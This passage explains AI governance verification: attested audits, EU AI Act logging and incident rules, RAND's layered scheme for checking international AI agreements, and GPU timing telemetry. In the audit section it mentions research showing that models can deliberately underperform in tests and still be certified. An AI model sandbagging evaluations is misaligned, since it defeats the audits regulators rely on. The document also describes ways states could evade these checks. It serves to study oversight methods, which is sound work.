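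Attested scores have the same limits as other test scores. In three set-ups on CPUs, the same quantized model got 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 percent of the MMLU questions right, partly because it sampled words randomly. A difference of a few points between two attested scores therefore means little. A developer might also repeat a test and advertise only the best result, so readers need to know how many times the test ran.

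The design also allows the developer to audit a quantized copy and then deploy the full model. An attestation proves that the copy came from the full model, but Schnabl and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that the audit is a valid approximation. Their two versions scored 7.5 points apart on MMLU, although the set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

A new system prompt or access to tools could also make an audited model more dangerous without changing its hash. The paper also cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform in tests, and a TEE would still certify the result. The public can't judge whether a secret test was good, so it has to rely on the auditor and the regulator who agreed on it.

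Everyone involved in the prototype must also trust Amazon, which supplies the TEE. Running the audit on several manufacturers' TEEs would make the result harder to forge. But the developer and auditor would have to send their secrets to every TEE, and a flaw in any one could expose both the model and the test.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access to evidence that users never see. Its main logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the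 period.

Article 21 requires the provider to hand over the logs it controls if an authority makes a reasoned request. Article 74 also lets authorities demand source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents as soon as they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, in some cases, the user organisation learns of the incident.

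| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU duties for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 is in a separate chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

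Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The article sets no deadline in days.

The AI Act does not require remote attestation. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity in high-risk systems but leaves the method largely open. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or a Merkle tree, so an ordinary log that the operator could alter might satisfy it. No major AI law appears to require attestation, and none of the control descriptions in MITRE's annex requires it either.

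The logging duties could conflict with private services that erase everything after each answer, because a high-risk service must keep some records. But Article 12 concerns events rather than complete conversations, so an operator could probably comply in many cases by recording times, model versions, errors and hashes of the text.

### Checking agreements between states

A treaty between rival states is much harder to verify than a company's compliance with the law. The state under inspection may control the data centre and its staff, and the inspectors may not trust the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Their working paper, published by RAND, divides the problem into four tasks:

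- Confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed.
- Confirm that the results of required tests are genuine.
- Make sure that known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
- Make sure that there are no hidden data centres.

Attestation could help with the first two, and Attestable Audits is an early version of the second. Neither can find a hidden data centre, because it would send no evidence. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people rather than machines.

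| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records what it runs | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | The method needs separate trusted computers and further research |
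| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely | Everyone involved may be loyal to the state |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Suppose a state declares a cluster of 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours of computing in 30 days. If the state declares work that needs 6 million chip-hours, but the power meters indicate that the chips were busy for 7 million, inspectors would want an explanation for the undeclared million. A real estimate would be less precise, because a chip's power use varies with the work it does.

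Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that the layers would be largely independent. This may be too optimistic for the layers that depend on staff, because a state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

The proposal is based on a review of earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work have precedents in other fields and could start relatively soon. Some security features are already common in AI chips, but many other technologies in the proposal do not exist or have not faced serious attacks. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and suggest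 requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that uses the verification equipment.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, try to measure a GPU's activity without trusting the GPU or its host. An outside challenger sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. The team designed four types of test:

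| Test | What the GPU has to do | What a late answer may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try many inputs until one gives a sufficiently low hash | Other work is using part of the GPU |
| Sequential puzzle | Carry out steps that each need the previous result | Something interrupted or slowed the calculation |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large tables of numbers | The units that do most AI arithmetic are busy |
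| Memory test | Hash data that should be in the GPU's memory | The operator moved the data to make room for something else |

The hash search depends partly on luck, so one late answer proves little. If p is the chance that an input works and r is the number of inputs that the GPU tries each second, then

average time = 1 / (p × r)

Suppose the GPU tries one million inputs a second, and one in 10 million solves the puzzle. A solution then takes 10 seconds on average. If other work takes half the GPU's capacity, the average rises to 20 seconds. But even an idle GPU has a 14 percent chance of needing more than 20 seconds for one puzzle. Over 100 puzzles, the average for an idle GPU would have a standard deviation of only one second, so an average of 20 seconds would be strong evidence of other work or of a slower GPU.

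The memory test works because a GPU can read its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from the host. If the GPU reads its memory at 2,000 gigabytes per second, reading 40 gigabytes takes 20 milliseconds. If the operator has moved that data to the host to make room for a model, bringing it back over a connection of 32 gigabytes per second takes 1.25 seconds.

Monfared and colleagues ran the tests on GPUs alongside other work, including a language model. They found that delays could reveal meaningful patterns of use, but describe the measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". A late answer doesn't show what other work the GPU was doing, and a state could have a hidden GPU nearby solve the puzzles while the declared one trained a forbidden model. The tests also use power and computing time. Inspectors could use them to decide which machines to examine more closely,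 but would need other evidence to prove a violation.
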